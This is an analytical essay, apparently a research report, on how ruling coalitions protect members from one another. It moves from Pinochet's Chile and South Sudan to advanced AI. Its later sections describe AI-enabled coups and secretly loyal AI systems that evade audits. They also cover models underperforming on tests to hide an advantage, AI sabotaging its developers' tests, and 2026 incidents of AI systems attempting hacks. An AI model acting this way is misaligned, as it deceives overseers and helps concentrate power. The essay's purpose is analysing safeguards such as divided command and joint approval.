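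On 5 October 1988 about 56 per cent of voters rejected another term for Pinochet. Matthei told reporters that night that the opposition had won, before the government admitted it. By Matthei's account, Pinochet then asked the other commanders for emergency powers and they refused. They had little to gain from helping him, because if he had overturned the result, he would have needed the army to keep him in power, and the constitution that protected their vetoes would have been worthless. Pinochet handed over the presidency in March 1990.

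The balance of power between separately commanded forces therefore best explains why Chile's junta adopted its rules and why they held. Fear mattered too, but the commanders could act on it because Pinochet could not dismiss the navy. Barros concludes that a dictatorship can bind itself when several independent bodies, rather than one person, hold power.

For most of those years the rules protected no one else. Barros finds that no institution restrained the junta when its members agreed, and they agreed on repression. The regime killed or disappeared more than 3,000 people, most in its first few years. Courts granted only about ten of the more than 5,000 petitions for protection that church lawyers filed in the first decade. Citizens got their vote in 1988, 15 years after the coup, partly because the commanders had distrusted each other in 1974. The vote took place only because a rule written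 to settle a quarrel among officers happened to require it.

### Constitutions written by new dictators

Chile's junta was typical in writing rules while its members were unsure of one another. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *Dictators as Founding Fathers*, argue that autocratic coalitions adopt constitutions soon after taking power, when allies know least about what the leader intends. A constitution lets the group that put the leader in power record its rights and defend them. In Latin American dictatorships since 1950, coalitions with constitutions stayed in power longer, as this argument predicts.

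Pepinsky's objection applies here too, since allies strong enough to demand a constitution might have restrained the leader without one. The finding also doesn't show whether individual members were less likely to go to prison. Mexico fits the theory only in part, because the killing continued for another decade after the constitution of 1917.

Rulers might also want rules that protect them after they give up power. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) describe why many scholars doubt that such rules can work. The commitment problem arises here too, because a dictator who has stepped down can no longer enforce the bargain and the new government can ignore it. Albertus and Menaldo nevertheless found that dictators whose constitutions stayed in force after a move to democracy were less likely to face severe punishment.

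Pinochet's career partly supports them. He remained head of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life under his own constitution. An amnesty he had decreed in 1978 shielded most of the officers who had killed for the regime. In October 1998, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, who was not bound by Chilean rules. Citizens got an election, but the same protections that made it safer for Pinochet to leave also denied many victims' families a trial.

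### South Sudan before December 2013

South Sudan's leaders had good reason to fear a split. In 1991, during the war against the government of Sudan, Riek Machar broke with the main rebel movement, and forces loyal to him killed about 2,000 civilians around the town of Bor. He rejoined the movement in 2002. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, he was vice-president under Salva Kiir, and both men had armed followers. Kiir's were mainly Dinka and Machar's mainly Nuer, the country's two largest ethnic groups.

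Kiir held the coalition together with money. From 2006 he brought rival militias into the army, gave their commanders ranks and salaries, and left many of their units intact. Oil provided about 98 per cent of the government's revenue. In January 2012 the government shut down production in a dispute with Sudan over pipeline fees, and for more than a year it had far less money to pay the commanders.

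The party never settled how to replace its leader. In early 2013 Machar said he would challenge Kiir for the chairmanship. Kiir dismissed him and the whole cabinet in July, and in November he announced that the party's main governing bodies were dissolved. A council of senior members met on 14 December to discuss a new party constitution. The two sides disagreed over whether to vote by secret ballot or a show of hands, and over a clause that let the chairman choose some delegates. Machar and his allies stayed away on the second day. That night fighting broke out among soldiers of the presidential guard, and within days government forces were killing Nuer civilians in the capital. By one estimate, the war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths by 2018.

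Members of this coalition feared each other, and neither leader could easily defeat the other, the two conditions that seemed to produce rules elsewhere. But many soldiers were loyal to a commander or an ethnic group, so the troops who protected one leader threatened the other, as with the two commanders and their regiments. The coalition had no equivalent of the Soviet Central Committee, whose verdict both sides accepted in 1957, or of Chile's navy, which could refuse Pinochet without having to fight him.

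Later agreements gave Kiir and Machar each a share of power and let both keep troops. Machar returned to the capital in April 2016 with his own bodyguards, and by July they were fighting Kiir's. He became vice-president again in 2020. In 2025 the government put him under house arrest and charged him with murder and treason.

The timing of the dispute over voting rules may have mattered as much as the rules themselves. In 2006 Kiir had only just become leader and nobody knew who would challenge him, so a secret ballot could have helped almost anyone. By December 2013 everyone present knew whom each voting method would help.

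## Would advanced AI make coalition members safer from one another?

Salva Kiir needed willing soldiers to fight Riek Machar. Beria's colleagues needed a marshal and armed officers to arrest him, and Pinochet would have needed the army to overturn the 1988 vote. Leaders' dependence on such people gave their colleagues some protection, since soldiers might refuse an order or follow someone else. Transformative AI could end that dependence. It could also help colleagues watch a leader and hold him to an agreement, so its effect on their safety depends largely on whom the systems obey and who can verify this.

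### Leaders who no longer need allies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could take over a state with AI systems that outperform the best human experts. Today even a dictator has to keep the allegiance of soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI could do their jobs, its developers could make it obey him alone. The paper calls this singular loyalty, meaning that a system puts the orders of one person or a small group above the law and everyone else's orders.

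AI systems might become loyal to a single leader without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a country under threat hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

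*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that security forces can overthrow a government, let others overthrow it, or refuse particular orders. AI would weaken all these forms of leverage. Suppose a leader spends 20 a year on salaries and favours for a minister and his followers, but would lose work worth 35 a year by removing them. He keeps them. If AI could do most of that work, removing them would save him 20 a year and lose him only 5, leaving him 15 better off.

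The threat of rebellion also weakens. Each time the leader automates a unit, power passes to him from the ally who commanded it, and a rebellion needs a larger share of the remaining allies to succeed. Eventually he may have enough power to stay in office without any of them.

Rulers have often tried to replace powerful allies with people of their own, but those people could become dangerous too. In Equatorial Guinea, Macías's own nephew overthrew him. A reliably obedient AI system would not seek power for itself. It would also help with a purge that a far-sighted ally should refuse to join, because it would not fear being purged next.

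The leader would not have to automate everything. Davidson and his colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. When Pakistan's prime minister dismissed Musharraf in 1999, Musharraf's officers reversed the dismissal within 17 hours. It might have stood if a few autonomous units in the capital had answered to the prime minister. Those units would have protected an elected government from its army, but similar units would equally protect a leader who was purging his colleagues.

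Forethought warns that a coup leader could replace all his human supporters, including the closest, with AI systems once he has taken power. An ally who helps a leader take power with AI may therefore be useful to him only briefly.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could free a dictator from relying on others, but *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because software crosses borders easily, the threat of prison does not deter it, and automation would leave many citizens unemployed and angry. If rulers can't trust their AI systems, they will still need human allies, which would be good for those allies. But senior members of a regime can be killed after it falls, as Saddam Hussein's vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, was.

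### Watching the leader and watching the allies

Before AI makes the allies dispensable, it could make their threat against the leader more effective by showing them what the leader is doing. A system with access to records of budgets, appointments and troop movements might detect that a regiment had come under the command of the leader's cousin and alert every member of the coalition at once.

The simplified version of Svolik's model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose an AI audit raised the chance of an alarming sign from 50 to 95 per cent when the ruler had taken more power, and cut the chance of a false alarm from 10 to 1 per cent. The table assumes the ruler holds 60 per cent of the prize and a coup still succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

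| | Ordinary signs | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which the ruler takes more power | 12% | 0.7% |
| Average time between coup attempts | 12 years | 240 years |
| Yearly risk of overthrow for a ruler who takes nothing | 3.4% | 0.15% |

Both sides would be much safer. The ruler would rarely cheat because the allies would probably find out, and the allies would rarely rebel by mistake or die in a failed coup. But once the ruler held 80, even allies with proof of cheating would have no reason to rebel, so a perfect audit would change nothing.

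If only the leader had access to the monitoring, he would get the benefits. A plotter who approached five colleagues, each with a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, would have a 59 per cent chance of avoiding exposure. If an AI system also had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each conversation, that would fall to about 2 per cent.

A state could probably watch its whole elite for little money. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) estimates that chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. If software as capable as a human ran on such chips, a leader could assign an AI to watch each of 300 senior officials day and night for about $26 million a year.

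This surveillance could help a loyal official. Al-Bakr believed Saddam's accusation against Hardan al-Tikriti partly because he couldn't see what al-Tikriti was doing, and an accurate record might have cleared al-Tikriti. But such a record would help only officials the leader wanted to keep. When Saddam had Adnan al-Hamdani killed in 1979, he already had years of reports from his own security services.

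Access to an AI adviser's reports is not enough to make coalition members safer if someone else controls the adviser. A coalition might give all its members the same adviser, trained by a company that one member runs. If the adviser found nothing suspicious about that member, the others would learn very little.

### Loyalties that nobody else knows about

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve an institution while advancing the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple versions that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the system's answers. It also reports that a widely used model looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Deferring to someone's opinions is much less serious than helping him seize a state,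 but the model's other users would have had reason to want to know about it.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that a hidden loyalty may also be active only in certain conditions. If it appeared only in a rare political crisis, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI had no such loyalty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests have recently failed to tell ordinary models from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

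Members of a coalition need to know roughly how strong their colleagues are. In a coalition whose members have powers {3, 4, 5}, the member with power 4 protects the weakest member because he knows that the member with power 5 is stronger than he is. If all three share an AI-run army that secretly obeys one of them, that member is by far the strongest, and the other two may be protecting the wrong person. The member whom the army obeys could also hide his advantage from evaluators by having the AI perform badly on tests.

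Suspicion can start a fight even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose the two equally strong commanders who have agreed to split a treasury of 100 are about to install a shared AI system to guard it. Attacking today is worth 40 to B, while the agreement is worth 50 if it holds. But B thinks there is some probability *q* that the system secretly obeys A, who would use it to take everything. Waiting is then worth 50 × (1 − *q*) to B, so if *q* is above 20 per cent, he does better to attack before the system starts work, even if A is honest but cannot convince him of it.

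An imperfect audit could still calm B. If he begins with a suspicion of 30 per cent and the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers his suspicion below 20 per cent when the audit would catch at least 42 per cent of hidden loyalties, and to about 8 per cent when it would catch 80 per cent.

B also has to trust the auditors. Forethought expects that if one project were far ahead of the others, only its own staff and AI systems would be skilled enough to examine its work, and those systems might share the hidden loyalty. If A runs that project, a clean audit should hardly reassure B.

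Uncertainty about hidden loyalties can protect a weak member. Suppose A already controls the palace guard, so that attacking B is worth 64 to him and keeping the agreement is worth 50. He should leave B alone if he sees more than a 22 per cent chance that B already has a secret force that would defeat him. Suspicion therefore deters an attack if B may already have the force, but encourages one if B may acquire it later. Members who were unsure which situation they faced could easily make opposite choices.

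### No time to respond

Saddam took 11 years to reach the presidency, and Xi needed most of a decade to dismantle the rules he inherited. Their colleagues had many chances to act during those years but used few of them. Forethought estimates that a fast AI system might do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in a day. At a month per day, it could do 11 years of planning in less than five months.

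In the earlier illustration, a ruler's allies had a 30 per cent chance of stopping each of his five power grabs, so he got through all five about 17 per cent of the time. If he made all five between two meetings of the council, the allies would have only one chance to respond, and he would succeed 70 per cent of the time even if they were as brave and observant as before.

Taking power requires more than planning. If a leader needs new weapons, the factories take time to build, and other people can see the trucks, workers and power lines. But if the army's existing machines already obey him, he can seize power by giving an order. In that case, the members' real chance to object came months or years earlier, when somebody decided whose orders the machines would follow. *AI-Enabled Coups* also considers a faster and less visible build-up, in which AI designs the weapons and runs the factories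 without human workers who might raise the alarm.

Members with AI of their own could respond faster too. They might let their systems block a suspicious transfer of command without waiting for a meeting. An automatic response would work best if it only froze the situation until people could review it. In the model of a contested dictatorship, six in ten coups target a ruler who took no power that year. If machines launched coups at the first alarming sign, nobody would have time to discover the mistake.

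Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow" or intervene, as Pistillo and colleagues report. He was talking about society as a whole, but the members of a ruling coalition would have the same difficulty. Many senior politicians would also understand the systems less well than the colleague who ran them.

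### Systems that answer to several people

A coalition could divide control of the important systems from the start instead of giving it to one person. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggests two ways to do this. Different officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, orders to a large force could require several people's approval, and perhaps a court could veto them.

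If different officers command separate machines, they can check one another, much as Chile's services did. The navy's commander would be safe if his machines obeyed him and the other officers' machines could not quickly defeat them. But such forces could also fight one another, as South Sudan's soldiers did.

Joint approval avoids rival armies, but the members have to choose how many approvals to require. Suppose five people control a force, one of them proposes using it to arrest another, and each of the remaining three has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing. Suppose also that in an emergency, such as an invasion, each of the five has a 90 per cent chance of being available to approve a response.

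| Approvals needed | Chance that the arrest goes ahead | Chance that enough members are available in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 22% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity protects each member best, but a missing member could leave the country undefended, and a member who is plotting a coup could veto his own arrest. The group could exclude the accused from the vote, but then any four members could remove the fifth by accusing him. In practice, members would also find out how the others meant to vote, so a purge with two supporters might soon have four.

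The group might require unanimity only for orders against a member. The AI system would then have to recognise such orders. An order to surround a member's house is obvious, but an order the day before to move his guards to the border might look like an ordinary redeployment. Developers would have to test the system on many doubtful cases, and a clever opponent would look for one they had missed.

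Using several independent systems would reduce the danger from hidden loyalties. If a single system controls the whole force and has a 20 per cent chance of secretly obeying one member, he has a 20 per cent chance of controlling that force. If there are three systems, each independently with the same 20 per cent chance of obeying him, he has about a 10 per cent chance of controlling at least two and less than a 1 per cent chance of controlling all three. This advantage disappears if all three suppliers built their systems with the same company's AI, because one hidden loyalty could then spread to all three. Forethought therefore recommends that different AI projects, as well as different manufacturers, supply the military.

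One proposed safeguard is an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that doesn't depend on the AI choosing to obey. If each coalition member had one, nobody could rely on the machines to carry out a purge, though any member could also disarm the country by switching them off. A switch would be much less useful against a purge by human police.

Access to the best general-purpose AI also matters, because a member with a weaker AI adviser may not understand what a colleague is planning. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have the best systems. A legislator or judge might then be able to check the evidence against an ousted minister.

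The members could also create a body to settle their disputes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board for a hypothetical single AI project run by the American government, with legal power to approve or block the project's main decisions. It also recommends planning in advance how to respond to an internal power grab. Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and a similar channel might help coalition members who each wait for someone else to object first. The board's power would come from Congress, so it would protect members only while the project's leaders still had to obey Congress.

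### AI as an enforcer of agreements

The two commanders had no court to hold them to their agreement, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could enforce such agreements. People with different aims could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems to uphold it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it later. Unlike a human judge or general, a well-designed system would not abandon the agreement for a better offer.

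Such an enforcer would not have to act every time. Once A has the palace guard, an attack is worth 64 to him and the agreement 50. If the enforcer has probability *e* of fining him 30 after a victory, the attack is worth 64 − 24*e*, so he will keep the agreement if *e* is at least 58 per cent. B's requirement is much stricter, since he has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the enforcer doesn't secretly belong to A. The commanders could therefore more easily accept an enforcer that often failed to act than a reliable one whose loyalty was in doubt.

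Game theorists have studied a simple version of this arrangement. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces it to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, in which players let computer programs act for them and each program can read the other's code. Suppose A and B each submit a program that keeps the truce if the other program is identical to it and fights otherwise. If A changes his program to attack, B's program detects the difference and fights back. Neither gains by changing his program, so they keep the truce without a court to enforce it.

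*Conditional Recall* also explains why this might fail outside a simple game. The players may be unable to inspect all the code, or someone may change it after the inspection. Large AI models make the first problem worse, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people can copy exactly but cannot read like a contract. To address the second problem, Forethought suggests that several people keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model and regularly check the model against it. That would reveal later tampering, but not whether the model was honest when they took the fingerprint.

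Someone has to build the AI enforcer, and someone has to verify it. One member's engineers might do most of the building because they are the best available, and the other members would then have to rely on their own experts to find anything those engineers had hidden. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that testers could put copies of the system through thousands of simulated crises and look inside it for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested. However, a hidden behavior could be triggered by an event that no tester can simulate. The paper considers it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually make its AI transparent enough to verify, but it doesn't claim that anyone can do so yet.

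*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with promises between countries, lists similar gaps. Training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intended, and countries lack reliable ways to prove to one another what their AI systems will do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests that before signing, the parties list every assumption they still can't check, who is responsible for it and what will happen if it is false. The list would at least show B what he was relying on, but it would do him little good if a false assumption let A take over the army, because nobody would be left to hold A responsible.

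An agreement also has to work in cases its drafters didn't foresee. The coalition might let a committee interpret the text, but if the AI always followed the committee, the committee's members could take power themselves. If the AI instead followed its designers' unstated intentions, the designers could do the same. Coalition members who agreed on the text might therefore still quarrel over who should interpret it.

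*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments nobody can break could enable extortion and leave people with no way out of a crisis. For example, a member might set his AI system to destroy the coalition's computers if anyone arrested him. That could save him from a purge, but he could also use the threat to demand a larger share, and a false report of his arrest could trigger the destruction. Users might also find a way around a commitment. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), better cooperation among some people can come at the expense of those left out, so an AI enforcer that kept coalition members safe from each other could also help them rule everyone else.

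### Splits and incidents at AI companies

Nobody has yet ruled a country through AI, so the closest evidence comes from the companies that build it. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

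One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, brought against the company in 2024. Dario Amodei and several colleagues also left OpenAI, around the end of 2020, and founded Anthropic, now one of its main competitors.

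The losers in these disputes lost positions and influence but kept their lives and liberty. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and raised billions of dollars for a new AI company, and Musk and Amodei also run competitors. But these companies don't command the courts or the police, and the police would have arrested Altman if he had tried to imprison Sutskever. These cases therefore don't show that people who control AI are gentler than generals.

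Sam Altman's return to OpenAI shows how much a leader can depend on his staff. He was reinstated because employees threatened to leave, and the company would have been worth little without them. A similar threat might be less effective when AI does most of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 AI had written more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic was adding to its software. By August it was also leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These are Anthropic's own estimates. People still set the general direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, so a walkout by them would still hurt the company.

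Misuse may also be getting harder for colleagues to notice. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Other AI systems help choose the 50, so if those systems are reliable, a serious case has a better than one-in-2,000 chance of reaching a person.

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that AI systems do not yet reliably obey anyone. Pistillo and colleagues say that these incidents involved systems being used internally or tested at all the leading AI companies, and included attempts to hack government websites and other companies. They also warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI system with aims its developers never intended helps train its successors and passes those aims on. Such a system could also sabotage the company's tests so that nobody there noticed the unintended aims.

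Nobody has shown that any system in the 2026 incidents was working for one executive against the others. The incidents do suggest that a leader who dismissed his human allies today would be relying on machines that might ignore the limits he set, which gives him some reason to keep the allies. But the same unreliability would weaken joint approval and AI enforcement, since the systems might ignore a veto or fail to punish whoever broke the agreement. Three independent military systems would protect members much less if they could coordinate without anyone's permission.

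### When a member could expect to survive

A leader with a reliable AI army might leave his former colleagues alone, since they could no longer threaten him. Rulers have often killed rivals because they feared a comeback, and a secure ruler could pay them pensions instead. But the colleagues' safety would depend on the leader never changing his mind. Even a 1 per cent annual risk of death would leave a colleague with only a 67 per cent chance of surviving 40 years. Escaping abroad might not protect him. Banisadr was able to flee from Iran to France, but Forethought thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI might come to dominate all the others.

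A coalition member who shares control with several colleagues is safer if none of them can use force without the consent of people who would be in danger next. He is still at risk if they all rely on one AI system that one of them built. He would need to inspect the system with his own experts and tools, and to know that nobody could change it afterwards without his noticing.

A coalition member could be reasonably confident of his safety only if it didn't depend on a single safeguard. Different people would need to command separate forces, human or machine, and use AI systems from developers who had not relied on one another's models. The coalition would need enough warning to respond before any member could overpower the rest. Judges and legislators outside the coalition would need their own access to capable AI and enough support, from human forces if necessary, to make its members obey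 them. Sutskever had something close to this last protection when he lost his fight with Altman, because neither man controlled the courts or the police.

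## Would fear of their allies lead controllers of AI to adopt protective rules?

The controllers of AI might adopt safeguards such as divided command and independent judges on principle, or because voters and soldiers insist. They might also do so out of self-interest. A controller who could lose a power struggle with the others benefits from rules that protect the losers, so all the controllers might agree to restrain the eventual winner, even though each would prefer to win without restraint.

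### Rules chosen before anyone knows who will lose

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan develop this idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People fight over a single decision because they can see how it will affect them, but it is much harder to see how a rule that covers thousands of decisions over several decades will affect any one person. A merchant may know that he would gain by seizing his neighbour's warehouse today, but he can't tell whether 30 years under a rule that allows such seizures would enrich or ruin him. Brennan and Buchanan call this the veil of uncertainty, and they expect it to be thicker when a rule is more general and lasts longer.

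John Rawls's veil of ignorance, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a thought experiment about justice that asks which principles people would choose for their society if they knew nothing about their own class, wealth or talents. A controller could object that he knows who he is. That objection doesn't work against Brennan and Buchanan's argument, because it relies only on uncertainty he really has. But their argument loses its force as soon as he becomes sure of winning.

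Theorists also disagree about how people behind a veil would choose. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had argued in 1955 that they would weigh each position by their chance of ending up in it. In a power struggle, a follower of Rawls's rule would protect the losers even if he were 99 per cent sure of winning, while a follower of Harsanyi's might not.

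### Courts as insurance

Politicians sometimes limit their own power because they expect to lose it. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argues in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that people who write a constitution favour strong courts when they are unsure of winning the elections that follow. A strong court works like insurance because it gives the losers somewhere to challenge the winners.

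In South Korea, one of Ginsburg's cases, the military-backed government and its opponents negotiated a new constitution in 1987 that created a strong constitutional court. Three men had a realistic chance of becoming president that December, and Roh Tae-woo, a former general, won with about 37 per cent of the vote. Ginsburg contrasts the South Korean court with Taiwan's, which had a weaker design and dated from a time when one party dominated.

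Roh later needed the insurance himself. In 1995 the legislature passed a law that let prosecutors charge him and his predecessor, Chun Doo-hwan, over a 1979 coup and a 1980 massacre. Five of the court's nine judges objected to part of the law, but the court needed six votes to strike it down. Both men went to prison, and the president pardoned them in December 1997. The court had not kept Roh free, but he had lawyers, a public trial and an appeal, and he survived. Ordinary Koreans can bring complaints to the same court, so the insurance came to protect them too.

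Matthew Stephenson, another legal scholar, modelled in 2003 why a party in power would go on obeying such a court. He found that real competition for office, moderate judges, and parties that are patient and dislike risk all help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying the court leaves a party 10 points worse off for each year in office and 30 points better off for each year in opposition. The party then gains overall from obeying if it expects to spend more than a quarter of its time in opposition.

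Fear of losing an election can also lead politicians to capture the courts instead of protecting them. The political scientist Maria Popova compared court cases in Russia and Ukraine in *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012) and found more political interference in Ukraine, where elections were more competitive. A government that fears losing the next election has more to gain from a judge who will disqualify its opponent.

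The insurance theory may apply poorly to AI for another reason. Korean parties expected an election every few years, so the winner of one could lose the next. If victory with transformative AI is permanent, the winner will never be in opposition and will have no selfish reason to keep obeying the court. The controllers would have to rely on what they agreed to before anyone had won.

### Five controllers and 10,000 units

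Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines deals of this kind between two great powers. In its example, the United States and China each have some chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. The example assumes that each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

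The same calculation works for a small group. Suppose five controllers can either share 10,000 units equally under protective rules, getting 2,000 each, or fight, in which case the winner takes all 10,000 and each loser keeps 1. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), 10,000 units are worth 4, 2,000 are worth 3.3 and 1 is worth 0. A member whose chance of winning is *p* therefore values the fight at 4*p*. If each has a one-in-five chance, the fight is worth 0.8 to each of them, the same as a guaranteed payout of about 6 units, compared with 2,000 under the rules.

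A member would refuse the rules only if 4*p* were above 3.3, which means he would have to be more than 82 per cent sure of winning. This result depends heavily on how he values resources:

| How a member values resources | Guaranteed amount worth as much as a one-in-five chance | How sure he must be to refuse equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| By order of magnitude (logarithm) | 6 | 82% |
| By the square root | 433 | 44% |
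| In proportion to the amount (linear) | 2,001 | 20% |

A member with linear utility values 10,000 units exactly five times as much as 2,000, so he will fight if he thinks he is even slightly more likely to win than the average member.

This makes overconfidence much more dangerous in a group whose members don't mind risk. Suppose each of the five believes he has a 40 per cent chance of winning. They must be badly mistaken as a group, because their estimates add up to 200 per cent. With logarithmic utility, each still values the fight at only about 40 units, so all five sign. With linear utility, each values it at about 4,000, so all five prefer to fight.

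Most people are probably closer to the logarithmic case. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that typical individuals would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. But people who have just seized a country have already taken a gamble that most people would refuse, and those who were too cautious or too pessimistic about their chances probably dropped out earlier.

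Ideals can also make a person less averse to risk. A controller who wants only comfort and safety could hardly spend 2,000 units, so he has little reason to gamble for more. A controller who wants to remake the world to fit a doctrine may think that five times the resources would do five times the good. Forethought notes that impartial values may scale more linearly with resources than selfish ones. A believer could therefore be harder to bring into an agreement than a selfish controller.

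Controllers would also be less willing to accept an equal split if there were more of them. Forethought's two powers would each get 5,000 from an equal split, so either power would accept it unless more than about 92 per cent sure of winning. With ten controllers, the equal share falls to 1,000 and the cut-off to 75 per cent. With 20, the cut-off falls to 67 per cent.

A favourite who refuses equal shares might accept unequal ones. Suppose one of the five has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the others have 2.5 per cent each. The favourite would value the fight as much as a guaranteed 3,981 units, and each of the others would value it at little more than 1 unit. If he took 4,000 and they took 1,500 each, everyone would be better off than in a fight. Some protective rules are harder to divide this way, since a right to a fair trial can't easily be split into unequal shares.

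Members who want an agreement should seek it early. Forethought measures the gain from a deal between two powers as what is left after each receives just enough to prefer the deal to a fight. This surplus is 98 per cent of the total when the odds are even, 60 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and about 9 per cent when that chance is 99 per cent. If the powers are level today but expect one of them to have a 90 per cent chance by next month, waiting will shrink the surplus by more than a third, whichever one pulls ahead.

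The side that is ahead might still prefer to wait, since its bargaining position could improve further. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer it enough to sign now, because an early deal leaves more to divide. This assumes that both sides agree on their odds of coming out ahead. If each expects to be ahead soon, neither will offer the other enough to sign now.

### What else frightened people do

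The calculation so far has assumed that the rules will hold. A frightened controller may doubt this, and he may also believe that he would do better by attacking first. Suppose he will get 2,000 units if the rules hold and 1 if they fail. With logarithmic utility, this is how much confidence in the rules he needs before he prefers them to an immediate attack:

| His chance of winning if he attacks first | Confidence in the rules he needs |
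|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 85% |

If a controller of AI would gain no advantage from attacking his allies by surprise, he should sign even rules that will probably fail. If a surprise attack would succeed 70 per cent of the time, he needs rules much more reliable than most that ruling coalitions have written. He also knows that his allies can make the same calculation. So fear leads controllers to adopt rules mainly where attacking first brings little advantage, and AI systems that could disable everyone else's machines in an hour would make that advantage large.

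He might also run away. Escaping abroad with 50 units would be far better than a one-in-five chance in a fight, and better than signing the rules if he thought they had less than about a 51 per cent chance of holding. Or he could submit to the strongest member in return for a promise of 300 units. If he thinks the strongest member has a 70 per cent chance of keeping the promise, and that he will otherwise get 1 unit, the offer is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 54 units.

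Saddam Hussein's frightened colleagues submitted in 1979. Submitting and fleeing both make things worse for the members who stay and resist. In a coalition whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, for example, the 5 can expel the 4 once the 3 has fled or changed sides.

The strongest member may not be afraid. He might run the company that built the AI, understand it better than the others and have good reason to put his chances above 82 per cent. The rest can still bargain with him for protective rules if he needs something from them, such as a signature, a police force or access to a data centre. Meng's argument about allies and posts applies here too, so they should bargain before he stops needing them.

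Treating losers mercifully can also encourage a fight, because safe exit makes defeat less frightening for a member who is thinking of starting one. Suppose custom guarantees every loser 1,000 units, which leaves 6,000 for the winner. A member with logarithmic utility would now refuse equal shares if he were more than 39 per cent sure of winning, instead of 82 per cent. But safe exit also reassures a member who would attack only because he feared for his life. The controllers would therefore do well to combine it with rules that make a purge difficult.

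Any agreement also faces the commitment problem once the members learn who is strongest. If one of the five gains a 95 per cent chance of winning, a fight is worth 6,310 units to him, while the agreement still gives him 2,000. Forethought notes that a power in that position need not fear sanctions or a bad reputation once it has won.

One of Forethought's answers is for the parties to grow at the same pace, so that neither ever reaches that position, and to retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The parties may even need to limit their defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept each vulnerable to the other's missiles. Five controllers might similarly agree not to protect their own data centres against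 a shutdown by the others.

Forethought also considers short agreements that the parties renegotiate later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a party that has grown stronger will demand better terms at the review, and everyone may race to be strongest just before it. Permanent AI-enforced agreements would avoid this if the parties could verify them. Forethought is unsure whether such a high-stakes deal between great powers would work, but is more hopeful than not. Five colleagues could meet and inspect one another's systems more easily than two governments could, but this closeness would also make a surprise attack easier.

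### Insurance for insiders only

Even if the five controllers solve all these problems, they may protect only themselves. Their agreement divides 10,000 units among the five of them and gives none to anyone else. A rule that no member may use the AI systems against another member would make all five feel safe from one another, but they would still be free to use the systems against everyone else.

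This weakens one of the arguments for early deals. Forethought argues for allowing them mainly because every party improves its own prospects and nobody else is hurt. That may be true when two people insure each other's savings. But if five controllers divide up a country, most of what they divide belongs to other people, and an agreement that keeps the five from fighting also makes it harder for anyone to take it back. Forethought would restrict some deals, for example by limiting how much of their future resources people can commit or by letting a later review cancel plainly unwise deals. Such a review would help outsiders only if they could request one.

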